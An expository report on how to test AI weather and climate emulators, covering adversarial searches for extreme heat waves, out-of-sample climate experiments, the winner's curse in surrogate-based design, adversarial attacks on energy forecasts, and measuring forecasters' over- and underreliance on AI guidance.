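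After 75 gradient steps, each based on an 11-day forecast, the air near the ground peaked at 38.9 °C. The heat wave was up to 3.7 °C more intense than in the most extreme of 75 ordinary ensemble forecasts. High pressure over the region had strengthened, as it does in real heat waves, and wind and humidity stayed within the ensemble's range.

The calculation is nearly the same as in an attack, except that the change only has to be plausible weather and can be noticeable. The largest temperature change was about 5 °C, which is far more than a typical analysis error but within the range of differences in the ensemble.

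In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) made small changes to the starting state of Hurricane Fiona (2022), which had moved north over the Atlantic. The altered storm turned west, as Hurricane Sandy did before striking the US East Coast in 2012, and its central pressure was more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. They found comparable cases for four other Atlantic hurricanes.

On its own, such a search shows only what a model can produce, with no observed outcome to check it against. NeuralGCM leaves out the way dry soil intensifies heat, so the real worst case may be hotter. But the search may also have exploited a quirk of the model, a risk illustrated by the unnaturally smooth winds and temperatures in Froelich and Engelke's altered cyclones. Whittaker and Di Luca recommend rerunning the altered starting state in a conventional physics-based model. If the extra heat disappears there,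 the search has probably found a fault in the AI model. If it persists, the red team has a credible heat wave more extreme than any on record and can start other AI models from the same state to see which miss it.

A search also can't find a heat wave that the model is unable to produce. If training has capped how extreme an AI model's output can be, the search will stop near that cap, and testers could mistake it for the limit of the real atmosphere. They should therefore run the search in a model with physical equations and then give the result to the AI model they want to test.

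## Emulators used for conditions nobody has observed

Some people who use emulators have to act before they can check the predictions. An engineer who sizes storm drains using an emulator's rainfall projections for 2080 has to lay the pipes decades before anyone can measure that rain. A carmaker that uses an emulator to choose a body shape relies on predictions about a car that hasn't been built. Weather forecasters, by contrast, can check Thursday's forecast on Friday and make hundreds of such checks within a year.

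Physics-based climate models face the same difficulty. In *Recommendations for Comprehensive and Independent Evaluation of Machine Learning-Based Earth System Models*, Ullrich, Barnes and colleagues (2024) explain that scientists find these models' projections credible largely because they rest on physical laws, which will still hold in a warmer world. An emulator can match the past statistically without having learned those laws. Developers have often trained emulators on the observations that could have tested them, so testers need other questions with known answers.

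### The recent past and a warmer ocean

AIMIP, a project that puts AI climate models from different groups through the same experiment, published its first results in May 2026. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models from six groups. Each model simulated the atmosphere from 1979 to 2024 five times, with observed sea surface temperatures and sea ice as input. The training data ran through 2014, except for one model that also trained on the next 18 months, so the last ten years served as a test. The rules excluded CO2 as an input because it rises so steadily that a model can infer the date from it and memorise when each major El Niño happened.

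Most of the AI models came closer to ERA5's average climate than CM4, a physics-based model from NOAA, did. *Introducing AIMIP* (Henn, 2026), a summary for the research institute Ai2, reports that the best models halved the error in fields such as near-surface temperature. The comparison favored the AI models, because they had trained on ERA5 and CM4's developers had not tuned CM4 to match it. Most of the AI models also reproduced the effects of El Niño well.

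The organisers then raised the sea surface temperature everywhere by 2 °C in one run and 4 °C in another. Nobody has observed such an ocean, but in both theory and physics-based models, the main response is that air over the sea warms about as much as the water, and land warms more because it is drier.

| Model | Warming in 2015–2024 | Response to the warmer ocean |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralGCM, DLESyM | Close to ERA5 | Land warms more than the sea, as expected |
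| ArchesWeather, ArchesWeatherGen | Close to ERA5 | General warming, with no extra warming over land |
| ACE2.1, cBottle 1.3, MD-1.5 | Too weak | Too little warming over the sea, and cooling over land |

The three models that cooled the land had all underestimated the warming of the last decade, so checking them against ordinary observations gave some sign of the larger failure. Eight models, some of them closely related, are too few to establish this as a rule. Matching the last decade was also not enough, since the two ArchesWeather models did so well and still missed the extra warming over land. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) similarly concludes that success on the historical record is necessary but insufficient.

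The way the test changes the input may cause part of the trouble. Sea surface temperature has no value over land, so some developers fill the gap with a constant. Nvidia's cBottle uses 290 K (about 17 °C), and this filler stayed the same when the organisers warmed the sea. The filler can't be the whole explanation, because ArchesWeather also used a constant and warmed, while ACE2.1 needed no filler and cooled. Testers should still repeat the run with warmer filler before they attribute the problem to the model's physics.

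*The Equilibrium Response of Atmospheric Machine-Learning Models* (Bosong Zhang, 2025) examined the same kind of test in more detail. It ran earlier versions of cBottle, ACE2 and NeuralGCM for ten years with ordinary ocean temperatures and ten years with 2 °C added, then compared the results with AM4's. AM4 is the atmospheric part of CM4, so the two studies' reference models are not independent.

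All three emulators got the increase in global rainfall about right, at roughly 3 per cent per degree. The heaviest daily rain in the tropics increased by 3.1 to 4.5 per cent per degree, compared with 4.6 per cent in AM4. Zhang suggests that the emulators could learn this from today's weather, in which warmer air already holds more water vapour and more vapour brings more rain. Only NeuralGCM, which solves physical equations for the large-scale flow, reproduced the extra warming that physics-based models show high above the tropics.

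cBottle's most serious error was in its energy balance:

change in balance = change in absorbed sunlight − change in heat lost to space

After warming, the planet's energy balance should be negative, so that the planet loses the extra heat, but in cBottle it was positive. If the simulated ocean had been free to respond, it would have kept warming without limit. When Zhang warmed only patches of ocean, however, cBottle's balance was correctly negative. Such patches resemble El Niño, which the training data contain, so a tester who had tried only those would have missed the fault.

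NeuralGCM came closest to AM4 overall but was less stable. It became unstable with one set of warmed ocean temperatures. It also drifted and eventually failed on three types of Nvidia processor, so Zhang ran it on Google's processors. Crashes are easier to notice than the errors in cBottle's output, because cBottle produced ten years of complete and plausible-looking maps.

### Conservation of mass and energy

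Physical laws require the amounts of air, water and energy to add up, so an emulator can also be tested without a reference model. *CAMulator* (Chapman, Schreck and colleagues, 2025) describes an emulator of a US climate model that passes this test by construction. After each six-hour step, it compares the global totals with the required ones and rescales surface pressure, rainfall and temperature to match. Even so, the emulator was too cold at high latitudes in the northern winter when the ocean was 2 or 4 °C warmer. Chapman and colleagues think this is probably because it doesn't simulate changes in land and sea ice.

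The energy correction can't fix such an error, because it makes the temperature agree with heat flows that the emulator predicts. If the emulator predicts that the Arctic will reflect as much sunlight as it does today even after much of its ice has melted, the energy budget still balances. Ullrich and colleagues add that conservation puts no useful limit on climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of CO2. Violations are worth reporting, especially if they grow during a long run, but passing a conservation test is weak evidence that an emulator will be accurate in a warmer climate.

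### Raised CO2 and withheld scenarios

Extra CO2 warms the ocean over decades, but it changes rainfall within days. The atmosphere loses heat by radiation and regains most of it when water vapour condenses. More CO2 slows the loss, so condensation has to decrease, and rain decreases with it. *Examining Fast Radiatively Driven Responses Using Machine-Learning Weather Emulators* (Mahesh, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an emulator reproduces this. In eight physics-based models, a sudden quadrupling of CO2 changed the sea surface temperature by only about 0.1 °C in the first month, so the researchers could keep the ocean fixed.

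The researchers used a version of ACE trained on 40 simulated years from EAM, a physics-based model, with CO2 fixed at its 2010 level. ACE had no input for CO2, so they connected it to a standard radiation program. At each six-hour step, the program calculated how much the extra CO2 would change the heating of the air, and they added the difference to ACE's temperatures. For a quadrupling of CO2, the difference was about 0.1 °C a day in the troposphere, far less than the changes ordinary weather produces. To separate this effect from the weather, they averaged 96 one-month runs.

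The standard version of ACE responded incorrectly. Mahesh and colleagues suspect this is because it calculates the rain at each place from information about the whole globe. Changes of 0.1 °C a day are common in the training data, but never everywhere at once. The researchers altered the design so that rain depended only on the air above a place and its immediate neighbours, and trained it on the same data. The new version matched the direction and size of EAM's global changes in rain and evaporation, for both raised and lowered CO2. Regional patterns agreed only broadly. Rain over land increased more in EAM, for example in India and parts of Africa.

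In this experiment, a difference between ACE and the physics-based model, EAM, is an error in the emulator. ACE's task was to copy EAM, and EAM can produce the right answer for any amount of CO2, even though nobody can observe how the real atmosphere would respond. Mahesh and colleagues call this a perfect model test and want developers to pass one before using emulators trained on reanalysis to simulate climate change. The test evaluates a design and a training method, so the same design could still go wrong after training on ERA5.

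The radiation program also prevents an emulator from using CO2 as a proxy for the date, because CO2 can affect the simulation only through the heating of the air. In a February talk, Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026) recommended that AI climate models in general represent influences such as greenhouse gases explicitly and let them act only on the physically appropriate quantities.

Other emulators predict temperature directly from emissions. Developers usually test them on a scenario withheld from training, comparing the prediction with a physics-based model's result. The test is too easy if the withheld scenario resembles the others. Suppose that in one training scenario greenhouse gases warm the planet by 3 °C and sulphur pollution cools it by 1 °C, while in another the warming is 1.5 °C and the cooling 0.5 °C. An emulator that ignores sulphur and predicts two-thirds of the greenhouse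 warming gets both right. It will also be right about any withheld scenario with the same proportions. But if the world eliminates sulphur pollution while greenhouse warming stays at 3 °C, the emulator will predict 2 °C of warming instead of 3 °C.

Womack, Bouabid and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal scenario design for climate emulation*, found that the standard scenarios are too similar to one another to train an emulator well. They used gradients to design an artificial emissions pathway that would train an emulator better. In tests with a simple climate model, an emulator trained on that one pathway did better than one trained on six standard scenarios. A red team could adapt the method to search for the emissions pathway on which an emulator and a climate model disagree most.

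Past climates can also serve as withheld scenarios. *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response* (2026) gave an ocean emulator the conditions of 6,000 years ago, as simulated by a physics-based model. The emulator captured the large-scale patterns but did less well in the deep ocean. Versions from later in training had smaller errors on the usual measures but did not always do better on this test.

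### Seasons as a rehearsal for climate change

Some researchers object that real warming is never uniform. Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues propose using the seasons instead in *No Epoch Like the Present* (2026). A model trained only on winters can be tested on summers, when the warming is real and uneven and observations already exist.

The researchers first checked whether a network's performance on a warmer season predicts its performance in a warmer climate. For each region, they trained up to 200 small networks to estimate monthly rain from temperature, water vapour and the height of the 500 hPa surface. They trained each design once on the cooler season and tested it on the warmer one, then trained it again on 1979–1988 and tested it on 2019–2025. In three of four regions, the designs that did better on the season test also tended to do better on the decade test. In the fourth,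 the researchers think the climate had changed too little to separate good designs from bad ones.

They then applied the test to emulators of clouds and other small-scale processes, which run inside a larger climate model. Seven designs, four seasons, four regions and three repeats gave 336 trained models, and each faced the three seasons it had not seen. Some seasons are harder to predict than others, so the researchers used a ratio:

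relative error = error of a model trained on another season ÷ error of a model trained on this season

For every design, the ratio generally rose as the test season became less like the training season. For radiation at the ground, a simple physical formula with 38 adjustable numbers lost the least accuracy across seasons, but it was much less accurate than the networks in their training season.

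Any developer has the resources to run this test, but its seasons all fall within today's climate. The evidence that it predicts performance under climate change covers only about forty years of past warming, and a model that passes could still fail at 4 °C of warming. The uniform ocean test departs further from today's climate but less realistically, so testers should use both.

### 100 years of training, 92,000 years of testing

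People also use climate emulators to estimate how often very rare weather occurs. A record of 100 years has only about a 5 per cent chance of containing a heat wave that happens once in 2,000 years. An emulator can simulate thousands of years with little computing power, but nobody has thousands of years of observations to check it against.

Wikner, Lancelin and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Climate Emulators Quantify the Statistics of the Rarest Unseen Weather*, avoided this problem by treating PlaSim, a simplified physics-based climate model fast enough for very long runs, as the real world. They trained two emulators of different designs on 100 years of PlaSim output, had each simulate 92,000 years, and compared the results with 92,000 further years from PlaSim. A heat wave expected once every 2,000 years should occur about 46 times in a run that long, which is enough to estimate its frequency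 reasonably well.

Both emulators produced heat waves far rarer than any their training data would be expected to contain, whereas FourCastNet could not forecast cyclones stronger than those in its training data. The hundred hottest events over France also developed much as they did in PlaSim. But the frequencies were often wrong. One emulator consistently made extremes too weak because it lost fine detail, and both had seasonal errors, apparently because they had no information about soil moisture. Dry soil makes heat worse because less of the sun's energy goes into evaporation.

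The usual alternative is to fit a statistical curve to the 100 years of data and extend it. The emulators did better after a simple correction to their average and spread. This is encouraging for insurers and planners who need the odds of rare heat in today's climate, but the experiment doesn't cover a changing climate, because PlaSim's sea surface temperatures repeated the same cycle every year.

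*AI-boosted rare event sampling to characterize extreme weather* (2025) uses an emulator more cautiously. The emulator predicts which of many PlaSim runs will produce a heat wave, and the method concentrates computing time on those runs. The method estimated heat wave frequencies accurately, up to about a hundred times faster than ordinary simulation. A poor prediction mostly wastes computing time, because PlaSim still generates every heat wave included in the estimate.

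### Forecasts of wind power and electricity demand

Grid operators learn by the next day whether a forecast of wind power or electricity demand was right, but they have to decide which power stations to run before then. An attacker can also feed their models combinations of inputs that no real day would produce.

*Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts* (2023) notes that wind power forecasting models often take weather forecasts or satellite images as input, and that an attack could be expensive for suppliers and consumers. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (2025) considers an attacker who doesn't know how a demand model works internally but can query it and alter some of its external inputs. The resulting false forecast is then used to plan how to restore power after an outage. *Mind the Intention* (2026) cites experiments in which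 attacks on demand forecasts disrupted restoration plans or raised the cost of running the grid.

How realistic these attacks are depends on the access they need. Imgrund and colleagues criticise earlier attacks on renewable-energy forecasts for assuming that the attacker can directly change the forecasts or the records of past generation. Querying a model is easier. An attacker might be able to make a thousand queries to an online demand model in an hour, but would need 500 days to make as many to a weather service.

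The harm again depends on the decision made from the forecast. *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* (2026) studied factories that plan their electricity use around a price forecast. The attacks changed the model's solar and onshore wind forecasts more than its other inputs. Suppose a factory needs 10 megawatt-hours and can run at night, when the price will be €40 per megawatt-hour, or at noon, when it will be €80. If an attack raises both forecast prices by €30, the factory still runs at night and loses nothing. If the attack instead changes the night forecast to €65 and the noon forecast to €60, the factory runs at noon and pays €800 instead of €400, although both forecast errors are smaller.

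### When the user's own search finds the errors

Engineers can choose the wrong design even without an attacker. They use emulators, which they usually call surrogate models, to score thousands of designs in the time one full simulation takes, then keep the design with the highest score. A design can score highly because it is good or because the emulator overrates it, so choosing the highest score favours overrated designs as well as good ones.

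Suppose 1,000 designs are equally good, and the emulator's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The emulator is right on average. The chance that any one error exceeds 3.2 is about 0.07 per cent, so the chance that none of the 1,000 does is

(1 − 0.0007)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.5

The winner's score is about as likely to be more than 3.2 too high as less, and on average it is 3.24 too high. The engineer has gained nothing, because any other design would have been just as good. A wider search makes the overestimate larger:

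| Designs scored | Average overestimate for the winner |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 |

Real designs differ in quality, which helps. If true quality also follows a normal distribution, with standard deviation *q*, and the emulator's errors have standard deviation *e*, the average overestimate for the best of 1,000 is

3.24 × e² / √(q² + e²)

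With *q* at 3 and *e* at 1, the winning design is about 9.2 better than average. The search was worthwhile, but the engineer should expect the design to perform about 1.0 below its score. With *q* and *e* both at 1, half of the winner's apparent advantage is error.

Decision theorists call this the optimiser's curse or the winner's curse. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows that it can produce large apparent benefits that aren't real, even when the model is accurate and well calibrated and the analysts keep separate data for evaluation.

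The problem is milder when the emulator only scores a fixed list of designs. Many optimisers instead follow the emulator's gradient, changing the design step by step to improve its score, which can take the design far from anything in the training data. This is almost the same calculation as searching for an adversarial perturbation, or for changes that would reduce the rain GenCast forecasts, except that the user runs it in good faith.

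*Deep Physics Prior for First Order Inverse Optimization* (Yang, Azizzadenesheli and Ren, 2025) demonstrates the problem using fluid flow through a porous material. The task was to find a pattern of permeability that produces a given pressure field. A plain gradient search from a random start found patterns whose real pressure field was off by 88 per cent on average. When the researchers restricted the search to patterns resembling the training examples, the error fell to 2.3 per cent. In an easier version, where the permeability could take only two values, the plain search was off by 5.2 per cent.

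Aerodynamic design shows the same effect, usually in a milder form. In *Flow-Corrected Shape Optimization* (2026), several methods each altered 20 cars until the emulator predicted 30 per cent less drag. Flow simulations found average reductions of about 14 to 21 per cent. Part of the gap arose because the emulator covered only drag from air pressure, while the simulations also included friction. In *Uncertainty-Aware Data-Based Method for Fast and Reliable Shape Optimization* (2026), the emulator's error grew during a search for better wing sections. Eventually the predicted performance kept improving while the real performance got worse.

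Some emulators also estimate their own confidence, and requiring a minimum confidence can keep the search close to conditions the emulator was trained on. *Neural-Surrogate Co-Design of Aerodynamic Shape and Control* (2026) optimised an aircraft for short landings with and without such a requirement. Without it, the predicted score was 160 instead of 192 (lower is better), but the emulator's confidence fell almost to zero, so the 17 per cent improvement was probably not real.

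An error that sounds tolerable can still be too large for choosing between designs. An emulator in *Knowledge-Constrained Shape Optimization with a Mixture-of-Experts Neural Operator for High-Confidence Design* (2026) was off by an average of 14.9 per cent on a family of cars left out of its training. Cars within a family differ little in drag, so guessing the family's average every time would have been far more accurate. After further training on that family, the error fell to 1.8 per cent, and the design search found a shape with 7.4 per cent less drag in simulation, an improvement about half the size of the original error.

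An emulator can remain accurate for the designs a search finds. In one wing-section task in *ShapeBench* (2026), the emulator and the simulation program differed by no more than 0.5 per cent for the designs from the four best search methods, and both ranked those designs in the same order.

### Checking the winners

Testing an emulator on a random sample of designs can miss errors that a search will find. If the emulator badly overrates one design in 1,000, a random sample of 100 has about a 10 per cent chance of including one. A search through 1,000 designs has a 63 per cent chance of including at least one, and may well select it as the best.

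Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, recommend testing an emulator by imitating the real search. The tester draws many fresh sets of designs, has the emulator pick the best design from each, and runs the full simulation or experiment on those picks. They prove that no other kind of test can give the same guarantee with substantially fewer simulations. They also compared 432 trained emulators on tasks where they knew the true value of every candidate. The results of a 120-round test closely matched how well the emulators did in real searches, with rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94, while the correlation for R², a standard measure of accuracy, was as low as 0.33. The candidates were settings and designs for neural networks, so the figures may differ for cars or wings. Testers have to repeat the test whenever the emulator is retrained.

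Ma and Zhao would let an emulator suggest anything but accept only true measurements as results. They cite an automated laboratory that used machine-learned rankings and reported dozens of new materials within weeks. Independent experts later concluded that most of the claimed successes were misidentified or already known.

Climate policy needs the same check. A planner might run 1,000 emissions pathways through an emulator and choose the cheapest one that stays below 2 °C. The emulator is more likely to underestimate warming for that pathway than for a random one, so the planner should run it through a physics-based model before relying on it. Physics-based models and flow simulations have errors too, and a long enough search will find those as well. A carmaker can test the winning shape in a wind tunnel, but the planner has no comparable test for the climate in 2080.

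## Forecasters who trust a model too much or too little

An engineer can check the design an emulator ranks best by running a full simulation. When an AI weather model puts a hurricane in the wrong place, the last check is often a forecaster who has a few hours to compare the model's map with other evidence. The forecaster may reject a wrong map before it does much harm, or ignore a correct one that would have helped. Testers therefore have to test the model and the forecaster together to find out what warnings the public will get.

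Underreliance, the opposite of overreliance, means departing from a model's output when the available evidence supported that output. Samotin (2026), who studies AI decision aids in the military, calls overreliance automation bias and underreliance algorithm aversion. A forecaster can issue a wrong forecast without doing either. If the observations and every other model agreed with a model's forecast, following it was reasonable even if it later failed.

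Requiring a person to approve each forecast doesn't guarantee that they will notice a bad one. The EU's AI Act requires people who oversee high-risk systems to be able to detect anomalies and interpret the output correctly. Mahendran and colleagues note that the Act doesn't specifically regulate weather forecasting, because issuing warnings is up to national governments, and they recommend voluntary codes that include human oversight. A weather service that adopted such a code would still have to find out how often its forecasters catch a wrong forecast.

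### How the National Hurricane Center weighs AI guidance

In 2026, the US National Hurricane Center added Google DeepMind's model to some of its consensus aids, which combine several models into one forecast (eNCA, *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, 2026). Dan Brown, who heads operations at the Center, told the news agency AFP in November that DeepMind's model and the Center's own HCCA are among the best aids for track and intensity. But individual models can "wildly flip" from one run to the next, so specialists decide which ones suit a given storm and blend them. They also study live aircraft and satellite data on the storm's structure, which Brown says an algorithm doesn't do.

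The Center updates its forecasts every six hours during a hurricane. Its director, Michael Brennan, told Meszaros that human forecasters provide continuity when the models' predictions change sharply between updates. For Hurricane Isaias in October, DeepMind's model predicted the track best but did worse than the Center's blend on intensity, so forecasters had reason to trust it more for track than for intensity.

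These accounts come from managers describing how the process should work. They don't include figures on how often specialists follow a model that turns out to be wrong or overrule one that turns out to be right.

### Why a forecaster might follow a wrong forecast

A model that is usually right teaches forecasters to ignore their own doubts. Suppose a forecaster's reading of the evidence raises a doubt about 80 per cent of wrong model forecasts and, mistakenly, about 20 per cent of right ones. Over 1,000 forecasts, this happens:

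| Share of model forecasts that are right | Doubts about wrong forecasts | Doubts about right forecasts | Share of doubts that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 240 | 140 | 63% |
| 95% | 40 | 190 | 17% |
| 99% | 8 | 198 | 4% |

The forecaster is equally skilled in all three rows, but with the best model, 24 of every 25 doubts are unfounded, and a forecaster who learns from experience will start to dismiss them all. Overruling the model at every doubt would be worse, because it would spoil 198 good forecasts to prevent 8 bad ones. The sensible response to a doubt is to look for more evidence.

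Forecasters often lack the time to assess the guidance they receive. Cains, Wirz and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring NWS Forecasters' Assessment of AI Guidance Trustworthiness*, interviewed 16 US National Weather Service forecasters with a median of 16 years' experience. The forecasters said they had more guidance than they could examine, especially in dangerous weather, and little chance to look into how each tool worked.

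Realistic maps also encourage trust. Some forecasters in those interviews rated a new AI product moderately or highly because its output matched their idea of how storms behave. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) likewise describes forecasters as valuing plausible output and recognisable weather patterns. It presents selected case studies to build their trust, including a record snowstorm on the US Gulf Coast that AIFS predicted ten days ahead, earlier than IFS did. Forecasters have reason to distrust an implausible map, but silent failures also look plausible, and successes selected by the developers don't show how often the model fails.

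An AI model's forecast also comes without an explanation. Michael Lowry, a hurricane expert in Miami, told Meszaros that forecasters don't know why the models get a forecast right or wrong, and Brian McNoldy of the University of Miami finds this uncomfortable. Experience can partly make up for the missing explanation. One forecaster told Cains and colleagues about building a mental library of which model does well in which situation. But Lowry notes that developers can update an AI model within months or even weeks, while traditional models change at most once a year, so parts of that library may soon be out of date.

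Forecasters usually check a doubtful forecast by comparing models. This works less well as AI models replace physics-based ones, because AI models often share errors. Consensus aids can also make a disagreement look smaller than it is, because they include the model being checked. If an AI model has half the weight in a consensus and its track is 300 kilometres from the average of the other models, it is only 150 kilometres from the consensus. A forecaster who wants an independent check should compare the AI model with a blend that leaves it out.

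### Why a forecaster might reject a right one

Forecasters can give too much weight to a single visible miss. If a model has forecast 45 of 50 storms correctly, a forecaster can expect it to be right about 90 per cent of the time. One more miss lowers that only to 88 per cent, or 45 of 51. But if the miss happened last week and left a town without a warning, it may influence the forecaster more than all 45 successes.

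Disagreement with other models can also lead forecasters to reject a good forecast. A forecaster who dismissed DeepMind's early track for Isaias because the conventional models disagreed with it would have discarded the best track available. Forecasters who smooth out a sudden change in the model's forecast to keep successive forecasts consistent delay the right warning when the change is correct.

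*Weather forecasting automation error type, reliability, and transparency affect use* (Short, 2026) describes two experiments in which 208 and 163 participants decided whether a school should close because of expected snow. They used automated predictions that were right either 70 or 90 per cent of the time. In one experiment the errors arose because snowfall is hard to predict, and in the other because the software miscalculated. Participants reported high trust throughout and relied more on the better predictions, but they still tended to rely too little on highly reliable ones.

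Following a prediction that is right 90 per cent of the time gives 90 per cent correct decisions. Someone who overrules it at random in a fifth of cases does much worse:

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74 per cent

The participants made a decision that a forecast user, such as a school official, would face. Professional forecasters have more evidence and more practice, so they may behave differently.

### What forecasters do with AI guidance

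*Exploring the Usefulness of Machine Learning Severe Weather Guidance* (Flora, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared forecasters with and without AI guidance at a US test facility in spring 2022. On each weekday for about five weeks, two groups forecast tornadoes, hail and damaging wind for two one-hour periods later the same day. Both groups could see an experimental physics-based ensemble. One group also had machine-learning guidance, calculated from that ensemble, that gave the probability of each storm producing each hazard. Each group had two National Weather Service forecasters and four to six others, such as researchers. The organisers assigned participants to groups at random, and participants changed groups during the week.

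National Weather Service forecasters who had the guidance did 20 to 25 per cent better for wind and hail on a score that rewards picking out rare events, and over 50 per cent better for tornadoes, though few tornadoes occurred. The other participants' combined forecast with the guidance was about as good as or better than the professionals' forecasts without it.

The results give little sign that people simply copied the guidance. Those who had it weren't significantly more confident, and they reported looking at more of the ensemble's products. But many said they felt able to issue higher probabilities when the guidance agreed with what they expected. Such agreement is strong evidence only if the two are independent, and here people's expectations and the guidance both drew heavily on the same ensemble.

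Flora and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have trusted the guidance too much, since people who volunteer for such events are keen to try new tools. The experiment couldn't show whether they did, because nobody deliberately gave them wrong guidance. When the forecasters with AI guidance did badly, those without it did too, and those may just have been difficult days.

Cains and colleagues asked forecasters about trust directly, so their interviews measured only self-reported trust. They showed each forecaster one of two unfamiliar AI products, for hail or for type of storm, and asked for a trust rating from 0 to 10. The forecasters then read about the product's training, accuracy and developers and gave a second rating. The first ratings ranged from 2 to 8, with three forecasters declining to give one, and the second from 3.5 to 9. Most of the final ratings were 7 or higher, although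 nobody had yet used the product on a real shift. One forecaster went from 2 to 8 but still wanted personal experience before trusting the product further. Another said they would "latch on to it right away" if they saw a model performing well.

*National Weather Service (NWS) Forecasters' Perceptions of AI/ML* (Wirz, Demuth and colleagues, 2024) combines those 16 interviews with 13 more about coastal fog, so the two studies are not independent. None of the 29 forecasters opposed the use of AI. The interviewers told 12 of them only at the end that the product they had been discussing was AI, and none of the 12 thought less of it as a result. One forecaster associated machine learning with "newer, better, shinier", and one saw the models as free of human bias. Several believed that the models keep learning from their mistakes, which is generally untrue. Forecasters who believe this might wrongly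 assume that a model has already corrected last month's error.

Others in the same interviews worried about people relying on AI models outside the conditions they were trained for. One said they would trust a physics-based model over an AI model for extremes. That was a reasonable rule in 2023, but newer AI ensembles have since forecast the heat records of 2022 better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. A forecaster who still applied the rule to every extreme might now be relying on AI too little.

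Records of what forecasters do are better evidence of their trust in a model than what they say about it. In *Development of a Human–Machine Mix for Forecasting Severe Convective Events*, Karstens, Correia and colleagues (2018) had National Weather Service forecasters work on live storms and on archived ones replayed as if live. The study had 30 participants over four years, counting three people twice, and software logged when they used or changed the automated guidance. In 2015, forecasters worked entirely by hand on about 60 per cent of the forecasts that could have used automation. In 2016, they let the software maintain the storm's outline in over 80 per cent of such forecasts.

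The underlying guidance had changed little, so Karstens and colleagues attribute the difference to the tools. In 2016, for instance, the software at first failed to save some of the forecasters' changes to the outlines. A tester who read the 80 per cent as overreliance would have blamed the forecasters for a software fault. Reliance also varied within a single forecast. When forecasters used the automated guidance, they rewrote its text or changed its probabilities more than 80 per cent of the time, but changed the outline only 10 to 20 per cent of the time. These counts don't measure whether the changes were improvements.

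### A simulated shift with planted errors

To measure reliance, testers need to know which guidance is wrong before the forecaster sees it. They can run a simulated shift on past cases, much like the replayed storms of Karstens and colleagues, and replace some of the AI guidance with plausible but wrong forecasts. The forecaster also gets the observations and output from other models available at the time, and issues a forecast for each case by the usual deadline.

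The most realistic wrong forecasts are a model's own past failures, but a good model may not have enough of them. Testers could also use a single member of an old ensemble forecast that sent the storm to the wrong place, or a forecast started from a deliberately altered analysis. Moving a storm across the map by hand would be a poor substitute, because the surrounding winds and pressure would no longer match the storm, and forecasters might notice the editing rather than the forecast error.

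A forecaster who follows a planted error has relied too much on the model only if the other evidence gave good reason to depart from it. Before the test, a few experienced forecasters with plenty of time should confirm that the evidence was good enough. For each case, half the participants should see the wrong guidance and half the right guidance. If both groups do badly, the case was probably just hard.

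Testers then calculate two rates:

overreliance rate = wrong guidance followed ÷ wrong guidance shown

underreliance rate = right guidance rejected ÷ right guidance shown

Suppose three forecasters each decide whether to issue a storm warning in 100 cases, and the AI guidance is wrong in 10 of them. Because the decision is yes or no, a forecaster who rejects the guidance is right only when the guidance is wrong.

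| Forecaster | Wrong guidance followed | Right guidance rejected | Overreliance rate | Underreliance rate | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 of 10 | 0 of 90 | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| B | 2 of 10 | 8 of 90 | 20% | 9% | 90% |
| C | 0 of 10 | 20 of 90 | 0% | 22% | 80% |

A and B are equally accurate overall, but A caught none of the errors and could have scored the same without looking at any observations. B caught eight of them. C caught all ten but has the lowest accuracy, because in 90 of the 100 cases the guidance was right and the forecaster only had to leave it alone. C might still be the best forecaster for the builder if the planted errors all hid storms, since a missed storm is so much worse for the builder than a false alarm.

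Most real forecasts are not yes-or-no decisions, and at the Hurricane Center specialists blend models instead of accepting or rejecting one. Testers can handle this by asking for a first forecast before the AI guidance appears:

weight given to the model = (final forecast − first forecast) ÷ (model's forecast − first forecast)

If a forecaster first puts the landfall at Tampa, the model puts it 200 kilometres further north, and the final forecast is 150 kilometres north of Tampa, the forecaster has given the model a weight of 0.75. A forecaster with good judgement gives much more weight to right guidance than to wrong guidance. Someone who always splits the difference gives both a weight of 0.5. Asking for a first forecast may make people think harder than they would on a normal shift, so some cases should omit that step.

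Ten planted errors are too few to judge one person. A forecaster who follows five of the ten could have a true rate anywhere from about 19 to 81 per cent. If responses are independent, 20 forecasters give 200 responses to planted errors, which reduces the uncertainty in the group's average to about 7 percentage points either way. At 15 minutes a case, 100 cases take each person 25 hours, or about three working days.

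The test will probably make forecasters look more alert than they usually are, because they'll expect errors. In daily work, serious failures may be much rarer than one in ten, and people find it hard to stay watchful for something that almost never happens. But at one error in 100 cases, each forecaster would need 250 hours to see ten errors. A compromise is to run some shifts with no errors and others with several, without telling forecasters which kind they are working.

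### Explanations, uncertainty displays and practice

Mahendran and colleagues recommend explaining AI forecasts to build trust, but more trust helps only if the forecasts are reliable enough to justify it. An explanation that makes people more likely to accept both right and wrong guidance would lower underreliance but raise overreliance. Testers should therefore run the simulated shift with and without the explanation and compare the rates of both.

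The forecasters in the experiment by Flora and colleagues could click on a storm to see five important inputs and how their values compared with those of past severe storms. Many barely used the feature. Some said it helped them understand the guidance, and others found it too much information. Flora and colleagues cite research from other fields which found that explanations could hinder people by giving them more to think about, and that they helped mainly when the AI was wrong or the case was unusual. If the same is true of forecasters, a test that includes only correct guidance will make explanations look less useful than they are. Similarly, Short found that showing the raw data tended to help most when the predictions were less reliable.

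An explanation can also be incomplete. For each hazard, the graphic showed the same five inputs for every storm, regardless of what had driven that storm's probability. Forecasters could see from it that a storm's inputs were unusual, but not why the model had given the storm a high probability.

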